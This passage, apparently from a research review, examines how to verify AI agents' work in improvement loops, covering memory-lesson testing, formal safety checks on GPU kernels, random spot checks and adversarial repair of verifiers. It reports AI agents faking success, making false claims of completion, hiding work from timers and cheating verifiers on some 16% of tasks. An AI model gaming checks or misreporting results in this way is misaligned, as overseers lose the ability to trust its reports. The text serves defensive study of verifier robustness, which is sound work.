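If D is 0.2, a check that rejects only 10% of good revisions must accept at least 70% of bad ones. An outside check can do better only if it supplies evidence that separates good revisions from bad ones more clearly.

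The hidden games were also an imperfect guide to the true score. In a longer run, SEAL accepted a revision that raised the hidden-game score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then correctly rejected 19 later revisions that were much worse. A check also cannot give an agent ability it lacks. On Pong, two of the four models tested with SEAL stayed at the lowest possible score.

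### Testing a lesson where it should not apply

A lesson saved in memory can come from a true success and still be wrong, as when the web agent used the haversine formula for road distances. Trying the lesson on similar tasks might not reveal the problem, since the formula works fairly well where roads are nearly straight, but testing it on two towns on opposite sides of a bay would reveal it immediately.

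Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, build this kind of test into the loop. Each proposed lesson must include when it applies, what to do, the expected result, and how to check for that result. The system temporarily tries the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 chosen to expose overuse, and 16 that the agent could already solve. It saves the lesson only if performance on the first group improves by at least 3 percentage points, no more than 5% of the second group fail, and performance on the third group drops by no more than 1 point.

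In one case, an agent learned to treat any request containing the word "reschedule" as a request to edit an existing calendar event. The lesson raised scores on the target tasks by 10.4 points but failed three of the 16 tests for overuse, which included requests to cancel an event or create a second one. The system narrowed the lesson to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points and the failures disappeared.

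In one run, the system saved 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Of those it rejected, 101 had improved the target tasks enough to pass, so a system that checked only for improvement would have saved them. Those 101 lessons failed an average of 22.8% of the tests for overuse.

Removing those tests raised the harmful share of saved lessons from 3.6% to 10.6% and lowered success on web tasks from 39.8% to 37.4%. Replacing the tests with a language model's opinion raised the harmful share to 9.4%.

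With 16 tests and a 5% failure limit, a single failure blocks a lesson. Even so, a lesson that goes wrong in 10% of such situations has an 18.5% chance of passing all 16 (0.9 to the power of 16). Tang and colleagues therefore keep monitoring saved lessons and stop using any that go wrong too often. Without this monitoring, the rate of later violations rose from 3.1% to 10.6%. The method also needs tasks with a reliable automatic check, which much ordinary work lacks.

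### Checking GPU programs during the search

Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, compared checking during a search with checking afterwards. They check for memory and thread safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use and its parallel threads never interfere with one another's data. A language model adds notes to the code about which thread may use which memory, and a formal verifier tries to prove that the program is safe for every permitted input. Another step confirms that the model has not changed the code itself.

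Claude Opus 4.8 wrote GPU programs for 11 KernelBench tasks and had eight rounds to improve each one. The loop kept the fastest program that gave correct outputs. The check added a requirement that a program pass the safety proof before becoming the new best. The researchers ran each task seven times with the check and seven times without it, for 77 runs of each kind.

| | No check | Check afterwards | Check during the search |
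|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a proven safe program | 12 of 77 | 31 of 77 | 77 of 77 |
| Typical speedup on the layer-normalisation task | 8.31x | 1.74x | 8.28x |

Across all tasks, the programs from the checked runs were 99% as fast as those from the unchecked runs. The faults in the unchecked programs did not appear at the input sizes used in the benchmark, so ordinary testing could not have found them. Many involved numbers too large for the program's counters.

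Checking afterwards meant looking through each unchecked run for a safe program. Most runs had none, and the safe programs were often slow early attempts. When the check ran during the search, the agent could repair a fault and build on the repaired version. In one run, the check rejected a program with a 6.4x speedup because multiplying two sizes could overflow. The next version kept the same design and passed. Such repairs had no measurable effect on speed.

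Only the checked runs included an instruction to write programs that were safe on all inputs, which may account for some of the difference between the two groups. The check also misses other kinds of false success. A program that defines a custom kernel but never calls it can still be safe, so this loop would also need evidence that the kernel ran.

### Spot checks

Some checks, such as having a person watch a robot, are impractical to apply to every result, but a loop can apply them to a random sample. If a reliable check covers 5% of results, a strategy that never runs has a 0.95ⁿ chance of going undetected for n uses. That chance is about 10% after 45 uses and about 1% after 90.

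| Share of results checked | Average number of uses up to the first check | Uses until the chance of escape is about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 229 |
| 5% | 20 | 45 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 |

If the check detects only 70% of fakes, about as often as the second model recognised Claude Code's false claims, the 45 uses rise to about 65. This assumes the misses are random. If the check always misses a particular fake, checking more results will not help detect it.

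Detecting fakes achieves little if the loop corrects only the records it checked. In the example of three strategies, correcting 5% of C's records from 1 to 0 would still leave its average at 95%, against 60% for A, so the loop would keep choosing C. Scoring each detected fake as −7 would lower C's average to 60% (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 7), which only ties with A.

The audit therefore has to change how the loop treats the whole strategy. After one confirmed fake, the loop should stop using C, withdraw all of C's unchecked successes, and undo what it learned from them. It should try C again only after someone has repaired the wrapper. In language-model training, attempts are not labelled by strategy, so the software has to search past attempts for the same trick.

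Random sampling can be wasteful when successes are rare. Suppose a model cannot yet solve a task and fakes its result in 2% of attempts, while the other attempts fail. Checking every rewarded attempt would catch all the fakes by checking only 2% of attempts. A random 5% sample would need more checks and miss 95% of the fakes. A smaller random sample of failures can still help find real successes that the verifier rejected.

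### Good results rejected, and time spent

Checks sometimes reject good work. In 13 of the 77 checked runs, *KernelArmor* rejected a program more than 1% faster than the one the run ended with. It had found a possible fault in the fastest rejected program in only four of those runs. In the other nine, it could not complete the proof or did not support a feature of the program.

Such rejections can also lead a model to abandon a good strategy. In early experiments, Opus 4.8 assumed that the verifier could not handle Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication and stopped using the library. Its speedups on two tasks were 2.2x to 2.6x, compared with 19x to 21x without the check. After Chatterjee and colleagues added one sentence saying that the verifier could check calls to the library, the speedup reached 21.5x. A check should therefore report "could not decide" separately from "found a fault"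 and state what it can handle.

Checks vary widely in how long they take. A receipt takes milliseconds, so a loop can have one for every action. Atinafu and Cohen's protections added about 2% to the running time when the agent changed nothing, and the clean scoring copy added about 25–31% with ordinary agents. Tang and colleagues' standard set-up tries each lesson on 40 tasks. A *KernelArmor* check typically took 12 minutes, and a typical run spent 1.45 hours of a six-hour limit on checks. Runs stayed within that limit partly because the loop checked only programs that would become the new best, an average of 4.4 checks per run.

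### When the check becomes the target

A loop that learns from a check may learn only to pass that check. Guo and colleagues tested this by showing agents their hidden-game scores after a rejection. Final scores were lower for five of the six models and unchanged for the other. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but the size of that drop is uncertain because each condition had three runs and the results varied widely.

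*KernelArmor* gave its agent far more detailed feedback, identifying the faulty line, which improved the agent's performance. This is probably because the proof covers every permitted input, so the agent can pass only by making the program safe, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A score from a few sample games can rise without any general improvement. Detailed feedback is therefore safer when a check covers all cases than when it covers a sample.

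Developers can also try to cheat a check before the learner does. Zhong and colleagues first had three language models try to cheat on 1,968 tasks without seeing the verifiers, and confirmed successful cheats on 323 (16%). They then set up a loop in which a "hacker" agent tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a "fixer" repairs the weakness, and a "solver" confirms that an honest solution still passes. The hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers share repairs between tasks.

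On KernelBench, publicly known tricks worked in 62% of attempts before the repairs and in none afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate when attacking without hints fell from 61% to zero, although a much weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, had made the repairs. However, an attack counted only if it logged a speedup of at least 12x, so the result does not rule out smaller fake speedups, such as those from a program that hides a third of its work from the timer.

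The solver turned out to be essential. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers replaced it with one fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard method for loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked that method, and the final verifier rejected every honest solution along with every attack. After the researchers had the fixer relax two rules, the verifier accepted 92–98% of honest solutions and still stopped the attacks.

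Results were weaker on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied collection of command-line jobs. After the repairs, known tricks still succeeded in 39% of attempts, down from 50%, and attacks without hints succeeded in 17%, down from 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. One repaired verifier compared an intermediate calculation with a reference, which stopped agents from faking success but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula. KernelBench tasks share one scoring program, so each repair to it helps every task, while many Terminal Bench tasks need separate repairs. For tasks this varied, a developer would still need spot checks after repairing the verifiers.
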